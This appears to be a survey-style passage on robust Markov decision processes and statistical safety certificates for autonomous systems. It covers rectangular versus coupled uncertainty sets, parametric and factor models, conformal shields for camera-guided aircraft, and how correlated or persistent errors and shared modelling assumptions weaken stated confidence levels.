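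The criticism would apply to a different calculation. Suppose the developers drew each slow cell's slip probability independently and uniformly from its interval, 0.0003 to 0.0024, and certified the 95th percentile of the resulting fall rate. High and low draws would largely cancel, and the certified rate would be about 1.7%. If all ten cells shared a single draw, it would be 2.3%, so assuming independence lowers the certified rate by more than a quarter. The rectangular bound of 2.4% is valid in both cases.

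The guarantee therefore depends on whether the true model lies in the set. Grand-Clément sets as an exercise the general result that, if the developers build the set from random data, the guarantee holds with a probability at least as high as the set's coverage. Correlated errors can make a certificate fail only by putting the true model outside the set.

### Two gates in sequence

An example with two unknowns shows when the rectangular bound is exact, when it is too pessimistic and when it fails. A robot must pass two gates in sequence to succeed. If the pass probabilities are p₁ and p₂, it succeeds with probability p₁p₂, and a certificate states the lowest value this product can take.

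First suppose that both gates have the same pass probability θ, somewhere between 0.90 and 0.99, perhaps because the same company made them. The coupled set is the diagonal of a square, and its worst point, θ = 0.90, gives a bound of 0.90² = 0.81. The rectangular hull is the full square, and its worst point is the corner (0.90, 0.90). That corner lies on the diagonal, so ignoring the link between the gates leaves the bound at 0.81.

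Now suppose the robot finds the first gate with a camera and the second with a depth sensor, so brighter light helps at the first and hurts at the second. Let the pass probabilities be θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0.4 and 0.6. The success probability θ(1 − θ) is lowest at either end of the range, where it equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the hull, each gate can have any pass probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so the worst corner gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. No lighting level could produce that corner, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. The rectangular bound is therefore valid, but a third below the true minimum.

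In the last case, the developers again believe that both gates share a pass probability between 0.90 and 0.99, but the true shared value is 0.70, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.49. The certified lower bound was 0.81, which corresponds to a failure rate of at most 19%. The true failure rate is 51%, so the gap in the guarantee, the ratio of the two rates, is about 2.7. A coupled set would not have helped, because it gives the same bound and also excludes 0.70.

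| Pass probabilities | Coupled bound | Rectangular bound | True success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both θ, with θ from 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.81 | at least 0.81 |
| θ and 1 − θ, with θ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | at least 0.24 |
| both 0.70, but the developers assumed 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The first two cases differ in whether one value of the shared parameter is worst at both gates. Grand-Clément and colleagues call the general condition simultaneous solvability, meaning that a single model in the set is worst at every state at once. A low friction value makes the robot slip more in every cell, so a coupled set with one friction value would give the same bound as its hull. A rectangular set therefore loses no precision when a misconception makes every state more dangerous, and it loses the most when the shared cause helps in some states and hurts in others.

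The loss can add up. Suppose a robot has to pass ten gates in five pairs, and in each pair one gate has a pass probability of 0.90 and the other 0.99, but nobody knows which is which. The robot gets through all ten with probability (0.90 × 0.99)⁵, or 0.56. The rectangular set allows both gates in a pair to have a pass probability of 0.90, so its bound is 0.81⁵, or 0.35.

A pessimistic bound can also lead developers to choose a worse policy. Suppose the robot in the lighting example could take a new route, which it completes with a known probability of 0.20. Developers who use the rectangular bound would compare 0.20 with 0.16 and choose the new route, although the route through the two gates has a guarantee of 0.24. Their certificate would be correct, but it would cover the policy with the weaker guarantee. Goyal and Grand-Clement object to rectangular sets for this kind of conservatism,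 which they expect to be severe when transitions in many states depend on the same factors.

### Conditions that change during operation

So far nature has chosen one model before the robot starts and kept it throughout. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, also considered letting nature choose again at every step. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set, both versions give the same worst case, because the worst row at a state depends only on how bad the possible next states are and so is the same on every visit. The robot's certificate therefore also covers slip probabilities that change from hour to hour, as long as they stay within their intervals. It does not cover the corridor on wet days, when the slip probability is 0.0091, far above the upper limit of 0.0024.

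The worst case over a coupled set depends on whether the shared cause can change during operation. In the lighting example, if the light stays constant for the whole trip, the worst-case success probability is 0.24. If the light can change between the gates, it can be bad for the camera at the first and bad for the depth sensor at the second, and the true worst case is 0.16. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this result. If a new row can be chosen at each step once the state and action are known, the worst case of a fixed policy over any closed set equals the worst case over its (s,a)-rectangular hull. Developers should therefore check that the shared cause stays constant while the robot operates before dismissing a rectangular bound as too pessimistic.

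A robot can also learn about a fixed shared cause. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and which action is which is fixed in advance. Over ten rounds, a policy without memory can guarantee only five good outcomes on average, by tossing a coin each time. A policy that tosses a coin in the first round and then uses the outcome to pick the good action can guarantee 9.5. If the actions could be switched before every round, memory would be useless and the guarantee would return to five. For convex rectangular sets in general, the best policy without memory can guarantee as much as any policy with memory, so the bound is no better for a robot that can notice a slippery floor in the first cell and slow down for the rest.

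### Sets that leave out the truth

Pessimistic bounds give developers a reason to shrink their uncertainty sets, and assuming independence when they do so can cause real damage. The robot's bound of 2.4% comes from one corner of the set, and the true slip probabilities are very unlikely to be near that corner if the only errors are independent sampling errors. The developers could therefore replace the box of intervals with a ball that leaves out the corners. The ball contains every list of ten slip probabilities whose squared distances from the estimates add up to at most r².

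Under the usual normal approximation, a ball with radius r = 0.00135 contains the true values with 95% probability if the sampling errors are independent. At the ball's worst point, every cell rises by r/√10, from 0.001 to about 0.0014. The certified fall rate drops from 2.4% to 1.4%, with the same data and stated confidence as before.

Suppose the simulator's friction is slightly wrong and the true slip probability is 0.002 in every cell, so the robot falls on 2.0% of trips. Each cell's true value is still inside its original interval, so the box contains the true values and its bound holds. The ball does not contain them, because ten moderate errors in the same direction add up to a distance of 0.0032 from the estimates, more than twice the radius, and so its certificate of 1.4% is false.

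In this comparison, the box is the rectangular set and the ball is the coupled one, since a high value in one cell of the ball leaves less room for high values in the others. So the ball is the set that relies on independent errors. The box's 95% coverage follows from the union bound, which doesn't require independence. Limiting how many states may be wrong at once removes corners of the box much as the ball does, and needs a similar justification.

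Keeping the box does not protect against larger errors, such as the one caused by the polished stone floor. The box's bound held despite the friction error only because the intervals were still wide after 10,000 passes per cell. After a million passes, the bound would tighten to 1.1%, and the same error would violate it.

Developers can safely remove a corner if they know why that combination can't occur, for instance because a single measured quantity determines the values in all the cells. It isn't safe to remove a corner only because the combination would be improbable if the errors were independent, since a shared cause could make it likely.

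## Uncertainty sets that tie states to shared parameters

If a single friction value determines how slippery every cell of the corridor is, the delivery robot's developers can model friction directly. They then have fewer unknowns to estimate, and each pass through one cell also gives them information about the other nine. The same data give a tighter certificate, but the certificate now also depends on friction being the same everywhere.

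### Parametric MDPs and pooled data

A parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are formulas in one or more unknown parameters. Each choice of parameter values gives an ordinary MDP, so a set of permitted values defines an uncertainty set. This set is usually coupled if the same parameter appears in the rows of two states. Schnitzer and colleagues show that any uncertainty set can also be written in this form, by giving each transition its own parameter and restricting which combinations of values may occur.

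The simplest way to use such a model is parameter tying. If two transitions have the same formula, samples of them are repeated trials of the same event, so developers can pool the counts. Suppose the robot's slip probability at a given speed is the same in all ten cells. The developers have 100 slips in 100,000 slow passes, instead of 10 in 10,000 for each cell. Only two unknown probabilities remain, one for each speed, so for 95% coverage each interval can have a 2.5% chance of missing the true value instead of 0.25%. The interval for a slow cell shrinks from 0.0003–0.0024 to about 0.0008–0.00125, and the certified fall rate drops from 2.4% to 1.2%.

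With the loose tile back in the seventh cell, the true fall rate rises to 1.9%, and the simulator does not include the tile. The untied certificate of 2.4% still holds despite this error, but the tied one does not.

Tying works only for identical formulas. If some cells slope towards the stairs, their slip probabilities differ from those of the other cells, even though all depend on friction, so adding up the counts would be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, covers this more general case.

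### A rover with two unreliable channels

Their example is a Mars rover that collects samples and returns home while a controller communicates with it through two unreliable satellite channels. The channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, are unknown. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known weights that depend on the position.

Suppose the rover has called from three positions. It has often been at A and B but rarely at C. For 95% coverage, each of the three intervals may miss its true value with probability at most 1.67%.

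| Position | Formula | Calls that got through | Interval from its own data | Interval after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ | 860 of 1,000 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.83–0.89 |
| B | 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ | 740 of 1,000 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.71–0.77 |
| C | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | 15 of 20 | 0.46–0.93 | 0.77–0.83 |

The method starts with the usual interval for each transition. It then turns each interval, with lower end l and upper end u, into a constraint on the parameters:

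l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

Each constraint is a strip on a graph of θ₁ against θ₂. The region U where all the strips overlap contains every pair of reliabilities that fits all the data. Considering only the pairs in U narrows the interval for C because C's formula is the average of those for A and B. Any pair that fits the calls from A and B must give a success probability between 0.77 and 0.83 at C. The method can produce a narrow interval for a position from which the rover has never called.

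Schnitzer and colleagues prove that U contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance of a miss. They divide δ equally among the distinct formulas, much as the robot's developers divided their 5% among twenty intervals. If no interval misses, the true parameters satisfy every constraint and so lie in U.

As with the robot's intervals, the errors need not be independent. But the proof requires the real rover to follow the formulas for some values of θ₁ and θ₂.

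### Larger sets that are easier to solve

The exact worst case over U is generally too hard to compute because shared parameters couple the states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use larger, rectangular sets, which still give valid bounds.

The tightest of them is the rectangular hull, in which nature may pick a different point of U at every state and action. Computing its worst case requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for every state and action in every round of the robust Bellman recursion.

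It takes less computation to find only the lowest and highest values of each formula in U, as in the last column of the table above. This requires two linear programs per formula and produces an ordinary interval model, whose intervals are never wider than the original ones.

The option that needs the least computation is to find a range for each parameter and calculate every formula from those ranges. For the rover, θ₁ lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and θ₂ between 0.65 and 0.75. Treating these ranges as separate gives an interval of 0.81–0.91 for A, which is wider than the one from A's own data. This treatment ignores that the highest values of θ₁ fit the data only if θ₂ is low.

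Some formulas multiply parameters together, as when an underwater glider may drift both sideways and vertically. The region then has curved edges, so the method encloses each product between straight lines (McCormick envelopes). This makes the region slightly larger but keeps the bound valid.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested these methods on six benchmark problems, with 100,000 simulated runs for each and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table covers the largest version of five of the problems and gives the range of values that each uncertainty set allows for the policy that is best in the true model.

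| Problem | Separate intervals, with tying | Range per parameter | Range per formula | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoids a collision (probability) | 0.63–0.92 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Rover reaches its target (probability) | 0–0.88 | 0.04–0.92 | 0.60–0.64 | no result in two hours |
| Betting game (expected coins) | 17.5–263 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 |
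| Customer engagement (expected cost) | 39.1–45.4 | 24–687 | 41.3–43.8 | 41.3–43.8 |
| Underwater glider (expected time) | 66–35,254 | 75.6–76.1 | 75.6–76.0 | no result in two hours |

The rover benchmark has 1.7 million states and six parameters instead of two. With separate intervals, the guaranteed chance of success was still zero after 100,000 runs. With a range per formula, it rose to 0.60, and the calculation took 38 minutes instead of 36. In other tests, the learner used its current model to decide what to try next, and using the hull reduced the number of runs needed to reach a given guarantee by up to a factor of ten.

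These gains are large, but the simulated data always came from a model with exactly the assumed formulas, so the benchmarks measure how much the structure helps when it is right. The rectangular shape of the larger sets does not protect against a wrong formula, because the method calculates their intervals from U.

### Factor models

Other researchers link states through whole distributions instead of single numbers. In the factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clement, each row is a weighted average of r distributions over the next state, called factors:

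P(s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ.

The weights u are known and add up to 1 for each state and action, while the factors w are uncertain. In a model of a patient's health, one factor might describe how a fast-growing disease progresses and another how a slow-growing one does. The set is r-rectangular if each factor can take any value in its own set, whatever values the others take. The states remain coupled because the same factor appears in many rows.

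Goyal and Grand-Clement treat nature's problem as a second MDP whose states are the r factors. For each factor, nature picks the worst distribution in that factor's set, given the current estimates of how bad each next state is. Repeating this until the estimates settle gives a policy's worst case in polynomial time. They also prove that some optimal robust policy for such a set is deterministic, whereas an s-rectangular set may require a randomized one.

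They expected factor models to be much less pessimistic than rectangular sets. But Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that if rewards do not depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set has exactly the same worst case as its rectangular hull. A row then enters the calculation only through the average value V of the next state, which is

Σ P(s, a)(s′)V(s′) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) × [Σ wᵢ(s′)V(s′)],

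where the outer sum on the right runs over the factors and the other sums run over the next states s′. The term in square brackets is the same for every state and action, and the weights are never negative. Nature therefore does best by making each bracket as bad as possible, and one choice of factors is the worst at every state at once. Letting nature choose again at each state, as the hull does, gains it nothing.

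The probability that the delivery robot ever falls has this form, since its recursion contains no reward or cost term for the transition itself. Linking states through freely varying factors therefore gives no tighter bound on such a probability than the hull does. The bound may still be much tighter than one from separately estimated intervals, because the hull can be a far smaller set.

The equality can fail if rewards depend on the next state. Suppose two states share a row that leads left with some probability w between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise right. One state gives a reward of 1 for going left, and the other gives a reward of 1 for going right. If the process starts in either state with equal probability and stops after one step, the expected reward is 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w), which is 0.5 for every w. In the hull, w can differ between the two states, so the rewarded direction can have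 probability 0.4 in both, which lowers the worst-case expected reward to 0.4.

Grand-Clément and colleagues extend the equality to sets in which the weights also vary, as long as they vary separately at each state. The equality also holds for models in which shared factors determine the rows of some states and the remaining states form an s-rectangular set.

### What remains hard to compute

Efficient methods for factor models stop working when the value of one factor limits the values another can take. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that any uncertainty set can be written as a factor model if each state-action pair has its own factor and the links between states become constraints between factors. Models with such constraints are therefore as hard to solve as models with coupled sets in general. In practice, causes often constrain one another, as in the rover's region U, where a high value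 of θ₁ requires a low value of θ₂.

Even the larger sets can take too long to compute. Computing the hull gave no result within two hours on any of the three rover benchmarks. Finding a range for each formula also failed on the largest version of a game with two simultaneous bets, which has 185,209 distinct formulas.

Some coupled sets are easier. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total deviation from the nominal model. If dᵢ is the size of the deviation at state i, the set contains every model with

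d₁ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ ≤ rᵖ.

The delivery robot's developers used the case p = 2 when they cut off the corners of their box with a ball. Such a set is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total allowance among the states, so its worst case is the worst over all these divisions. Kumar and colleagues use this to derive an equivalent problem, called the dual, and a way to evaluate policies that is much faster than brute-force search. But faster computation doesn't make the set more likely to contain the true model, and a limit on the total deviation doesn't represent any physical cause that could justify it.

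### Certificates for many parameter values

The rover's channel reliabilities are unknown but fixed, whereas the wind affecting a delivery drone changes from day to day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day as a new environment whose parameters come from an unknown probability distribution. They bound the violation risk, the probability that a policy performs worse than a stated level in a new environment.

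Their method divides the sampled environments into two groups, then trains a policy on one and tests it on the other. In each test environment, it learns intervals from recorded runs and calculates a lower bound on the policy's performance there. A technique called scenario optimisation then turns these bounds into a guarantee for new environments.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the developers could measure performance exactly on each of n test days. The probability that more than a fraction ε of all days are worse than the worst test day is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 100 test days, they could be 95% confident that at most 3% of all days are worse than the worst test day. The theorem in the paper also allows for errors in estimating each day's performance. Developers can certify a higher level of performance by discarding the few worst environments, but this increases the violation risk.

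This approach handles a shared cause well because each sample is a whole environment. In the corridor that cleaners mop one day in ten, 100 test days would almost certainly include some wet ones. The robot falls on 8.7% of trips on wet days, and the worst test day would set the certified level. The independence assumption now applies to the environments. Test days flown in a single summer share a season, so the 3% doesn't cover winter storms.

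In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) instead prove a bound on the probability of harm for every parameter value in a given region. They add the parameters to the state and keep them constant during operation, which turns a parametric MDP into an ordinary one. They then look for a nonnegative function of the state and parameters that starts low, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. If the function starts at h, the probability of harm is at most h.

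For the delivery robot, suppose every slow cell has the same slip probability θ. Let the function be (11 − i)θ in cell i, 1 in the stairwell and 0 at the lift. From cell i, its average value after one step is

θ × 1 + (1 − θ)(10 − i)θ,

which is at most θ + (10 − i)θ, or (11 − i)θ, the value it had before the step. The function starts at 10θ, so the robot falls with probability at most 10θ. The developers could thus certify a fall rate below 1% for any floor where θ is below 0.001, and ask the owner of each building to test the floor. Anyone can check this proof one state at a time.

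Mallik and Žikelić's algorithms search for such functions and can also divide the parameter values into regions where a requirement provably holds and regions where it provably fails. The method works for continuous states, such as exact positions, but Mallik and Žikelić have tested it only on random walks.

Moldovan and Abbeel addressed a related problem much earlier in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They gave a learning agent a probability distribution over whole models, so that what it found at one state could change its beliefs about others. They called a policy safe if the agent could return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, averaged over those beliefs. Because finding the best policy under this condition is NP-hard, they used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested the method on a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.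 Averaging over beliefs accounts for correlations between states, but the calculated risk is only as accurate as the beliefs and omits any hazard to which they assign zero probability.

### A fault that the parameters leave out

Suppose the rover calls up to three times from position C and is lost if all three calls fail. The projected interval guarantees that each call succeeds with probability at least 0.77, so the certificate bounds losses at 0.23³, or 1.2%, of missions. An interval based only on the calls from C guarantees a success probability of 0.46, which gives a bound of 0.54³, or 16%.

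The true reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, which would give a success probability of 0.80 at C. But the ground there slopes, and on one call in five the antenna points too low to reach either satellite. No formula includes this third fault, which lowers the true success probability to 0.8 × 0.80, or 0.64, so the rover is lost on 0.36³, or 4.7%, of missions. The gap in the guarantee is almost 4. The wider bound of 16% still holds, because the interval from C's own data contains 0.64. Those data would not reveal the fault, since 15 successes in 20 calls would be unsurprising at either 0.64 or 0.80.

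The method includes a check on the formulas. If they are right, the region U is empty with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the model and fall back on the separate intervals. After 100 calls from C with 64 successes, the upper end of C's interval would be about 0.75. The calls from A and B require a value of at least 0.77 there, so U would be empty and the engineers would know that something was wrong. But they shared parameters to avoid making 100 calls from C. The check is weakest at states with little data, where sharing parameters tightens the bound most.

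Some unmodelled faults are harmless. If the antenna pointed too low on one call in five at every position, the estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ would both be a fifth lower, and the certificate would still be correct. The dangerous faults affect some positions more than others, or begin after the engineers have collected their data.

Separate intervals don't protect against a fault that begins after the data are collected. If the rover had made 1,000 calls from C before the ground shifted, C's own interval would also be about 0.77–0.83, and both bounds would fail. In the example, the wider set contains the true value only because an estimate from 20 calls is so imprecise. Developers who can't test the formula for C could report both bounds, 1.2% if the formula holds and 16% without assuming it does.

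## Confidence levels that depend on one shared assumption

The confidence level of separate intervals still assumes that the data describe the environment the system will operate in, even though the intervals do not rely on a formula that links the states.

### How an uncertainty set gets its coverage

As with the delivery robot, each interval may miss its true value with probability at most γ = δ/N, where N is the number of unknown transition probabilities and δ is the allowed probability that at least one interval misses. The usual intervals computed from counts require repeated trials of an action to be independent and to have the same success probability. If the developers have never tried an action, Schnitzer and colleagues give its transitions the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains the true value.

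Suppose a model has a million unknown transition probabilities and δ = 0.001, so each interval may miss with a probability of one in a billion. The union bound gives a 0.001 chance of any miss. If the misses were independent, the chance would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ = 0.0009995.

If all the intervals always missed together, the chance that at least one misses would be only one in a billion. Dependence between sampling errors cannot raise that chance above 0.001, and developers would gain almost nothing by proving independence.

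The same reasoning works for the errors of a perception network. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate how often a network reports each possible position when the true position is known. These estimates are dependent because the network assigns each image to only one position. The union bound allows for this dependence without further argument.

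Dividing δ among so many intervals also costs surprisingly little precision. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, gives an interval from n samples a half-width of

√(ln(2/γ) / 2n).

With 1,000 samples, a single interval with γ = 0.001 has a half-width of 0.062. With γ at one in a billion, the half-width is 0.103, so each of the million intervals is only 1.7 times as wide as a single interval would be.

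### One assumption behind a million intervals

The intervals all depend on the same assumptions: the samples represent the conditions of use, the environment stays the same after sampling, and the list of states includes everything that affects the next transition.

Let q be the probability that at least one of these assumptions is false. In that case the data put no limit on the chance of a miss, so the developers have to count a miss as certain. This gives

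P(the set misses the truth) ≤ (1 − q)δ + q ≤ δ + q.

With δ = 0.001 and q = 0.02, the bound is 0.021, which is 21 times the stated figure. If the developers lower δ to one in a million, the bound only falls to about 0.02, which is 20,000 times the new stated figure.

δ and q can be added because both can be read as frequencies. δ is a frequency over repeated sampling, and q, which is a judgement when applied to one particular simulator, can also be the fraction of certified systems whose assumptions are false. If that fraction is 2% in a large group, up to about 2.1% of the group's uncertainty sets will exclude the truth. Developers who would rather not estimate q can still report δ, as long as they say that it is conditional on the assumptions.

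The stated coverage is wrong because it leaves out q, the probability that the shared assumption is false, not because the assumption is shared. Coverage requires every interval to be right, so the intervals form a series system, which fails if any one of them fails. In such a system, a shared cause of error does less harm than many separate ones. If each of the million estimates had its own independent 2% chance of a modelling error, at least one interval would almost certainly miss the true value.

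### How more data can exclude the truth

Suppose each of the million transition probabilities is the chance of some dangerous outcome. The simulator has 0.10 for all of them, and the true value is 0.13. The developers use Hoeffding intervals, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a miss:

| Samples per transition | Half-width | Typical interval | Intervals that contain 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 0–0.20 | practically all |
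| 12,000 | 0.030 | 0.07–0.13 | about half |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.09–0.11 | practically none |

The stated coverage is 99.9% in every row. With 1,000 samples, the set contains the truth because the allowance for noise is more than three times the bias. But with 100,000 samples, the set excludes the truth at almost every state.

The developers could add an allowance for bias to each interval. Adding 0.03 to each side would widen the last interval to 0.06–0.14, which contains the true value. The half-width would then be at least 0.03 however many simulations they ran, which seems right, since simulation can't show how far the simulator is from reality. They would need real measurements to set the size of the allowance.

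Scarbro and Mangal offer their intervals partly as protection against deployment shift, a change in the network's error rates between the labelled data and actual use. The intervals do give some protection, but their width depends on the number of labelled images, not on how much conditions might change. A team that labels a hundred times as many images gets intervals about a tenth as wide, and correspondingly less protection against a shift.

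### A guarantee for each observation

Conformal prediction attaches a confidence level to the output of any trained model by returning a set of answers instead of one. The developers set aside some labelled examples, called calibration data, and score each by how badly the model did on it. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the method returns every answer that would score at or below the cutoff.

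The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the returned set contains the true answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets.

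If the stated chance of a miss is α and exchangeability is false with probability q, the actual chance of a miss is at most α + q, by the same argument as before. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.02, the bound is 7%, which is 1.4 times the stated chance. The same doubt about exchangeability raises the bound by a much larger factor when the stated confidence is 99.9% instead of 95%.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used conformal prediction in a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Their example is an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The aeroplane is always in one of 15 states, each combining one of five bands of distance from the line with one of three bands of heading. A neural network reads each image, and the conformal step turns its output into a set of possible states. The shield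 permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set, and the aeroplane is stuck if there are none.

If an aeroplane always knows its position, starts safely and never gets stuck, and the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the probability of an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This proven bound covers the whole run. For an aeroplane that relies on the camera, there is only the conformal guarantee, which covers one observation at a time.

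Even that guarantee does not apply directly to the shielded aeroplane. The calibration data come from an unshielded agent that acts at random, but the shield changes which positions the aeroplane visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded agent, recalibrating on the new data and repeating. They do not prove that this restores the guarantee for single actions or give a bound for whole runs, and they leave both to future work.

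### Repeated errors along one run

If the 95% guarantee did hold for every observation, the expected number of misses over 30 observations would be at most 1.5, regardless of how the misses depended on one another. But the guarantee would not limit how many misses could occur in a row.

Whether errors are independent matters when harm requires several in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software remembers objects between images, so it loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive missed detections. A crash requires five more consecutive misses, or 14 in total.

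Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 14 consecutive images is 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Suppose instead that low sun tends to last, so that after one miss the next image is also a miss with probability 0.9. The probability becomes 0.05 × 0.9¹³, or 1.3%. The detector still misses the vehicle in 5% of images overall, so testing it on separate images would not reveal the difference.

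Persistence has the opposite effect if a single miss is enough to cause harm. The chance of at least one miss in 30 images is 79% if the misses are independent and 18% in the low-sun example, because the misses are concentrated in fewer runs.

In recent measurements of language models, errors also persist, but less strongly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined step-by-step reasoning in which a model must track a changing situation, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct, three errors in a row are about seven times as likely as they would be with independent errors at the same average rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an early coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed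 edit. Some of that difference may arise because hard tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones.

Theory offers some reassurance about single predictions. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, study conformal prediction when successive observations depend on one another but the process does not drift. In the simplest case, with n calibration points, the coverage of the next observation falls short of its target by at most

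τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ),

for whichever gap τ makes this smallest. Here β(τ) measures how far observations on either side of a gap of τ steps are from being independent. If images become independent once 50 others separate them, 5,000 calibration images keep the shortfall to one percentage point. Barber and Pananjady also prove that no bound of this form can be better by more than a constant factor. But their result concerns the chance of a miss at one future moment, which is 5% in both versions of the driving example.

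### Guarantees for a whole run

Scarbro and Mangal's later shield does come with a lower bound on the probability that a whole run stays safe. The aeroplane keeps a set of probability distributions over its possible positions and updates them after every action and observation. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being acceptable meets a chosen threshold under every distribution in the set. With a threshold of 0.95 and no other source of risk, the aeroplane stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In two sets of 200 simulated runs, it avoided failure in 66% of runs in one set and 73% in the other.

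They also compared this shield with the conformal one on the same simulated aeroplane, assuming no shift in the data. At the settings with the fewest failures, 32% of the new shield's runs failed and 46% got stuck. With the conformal shield, 12.5% failed and 85.5% got stuck, so it avoided failures mainly by stopping the aeroplane.

The proof of the bound for a run doesn't assume that errors at different steps are independent, because it conditions each step on everything that has happened so far. It also lets the network's error rates change from step to step, within their intervals. But the bound can still fail if errors persist. Suppose the network misreads 5% of images from a certain position, averaged over all weather, and the interval is 4–6%. In low sun, the chance of a misreading may rise to 90% after the first one, which is far outside the interval even though the average is within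 it. The simulations did not test this, since they fixed the error rates for each run and then drew each observation independently.

Other models differ in how they treat lasting conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) draws new environmental conditions at every time step, so glare in one image does not make glare in the next more likely. It also checks the guarantee separately in a deployment setting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates the network's errors separately for each combination of condition and state, so one condition can affect many steps in a row. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a bounded bias in the perception error, along with noise and random jumps. The last two approaches seem better suited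 to glare, though developers still have to list the conditions or know the bound on the bias.

Correlated errors do not always reduce coverage. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) reports a controlled study in which a hidden event corrupted several perceived features together, while the method treated them as independent. The probability the method assigned to its sets of possible states stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true probability. The method became more conservative, with sets up to 4.6 times as large as they would have been under the correct joint distribution. The errors were correlated across features, however, so the result may not extend to errors that persist over time.

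### Stating and monitoring the assumptions

Developers can reply that every safety argument has assumptions, and that theirs are at least explicit enough to test. A shared assumption is in one way easier to test than a million separate ones, because evidence from any state helps test it. In the biased-simulator example, the larger dataset took 100 billion simulated trials, but about 1,000 independent real trials, from any of the transitions, would have a 90% chance of distinguishing 0.13 from 0.10 at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

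The delivery robot's developers could do the same by boarding up the stairwell and driving the robot slowly over 300 one-metre cells of the real corridor in thirty trips. If the floor were polished stone, with a slip probability of 0.01 per cell, they would see at least one slip with 95% probability. The trips would probably expose a false belief about the floor that no amount of simulation could. But if the developers made all the trips on one dry afternoon, they would not learn how often the robot slips on mornings when the cleaners mop.

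Checks on the original data are weaker. Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty parameter region as evidence against the assumed formulas. But if a simulator uses the wrong friction everywhere, its data are consistent with one another. Some friction value then fits them all and the region is not empty, so the check does not detect the error.

Monitoring during operation has to separate a false assumption from bad luck, and persistent errors make that harder. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, ask what to conclude if intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contain only 85% of later observations. With n calibration points and m later ones, they show that under fairly general conditions the standard error of the observed coverage is about

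σ√(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² adds up the covariances between hits and misses at all time lags. If n and m are both 1,000 and the misses are independent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A shortfall of five points is then 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. If successive hits and misses instead have a correlation of 0.8 that dies away geometrically, the standard error triples to 4.0 points, and the same shortfall is unremarkable. For some processes with very long memory, the uncertainty shrinks more slowly still and no longer follows a normal distribution, so Zhai and colleagues estimate it from blocks of past data.

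Such a test also needs the true values. A power company learns the actual demand soon after forecasting it, but an aeroplane that relies on its camera has no record of its true position. A second position sensor could supply one, provided the same glare or fog doesn't affect it too.

Some monitors avoid this need by monitoring the network itself. *TRIM* (2026) tracks simple statistics of a lidar object detector's internal activity over several frames to warn of objects that the detector is missing or about to miss. It separated failures from successes better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor, which is encouraging for errors that build up over time. *TRIM* presents this as a lightweight supervisory signal and does not claim that it can assure safety by itself.

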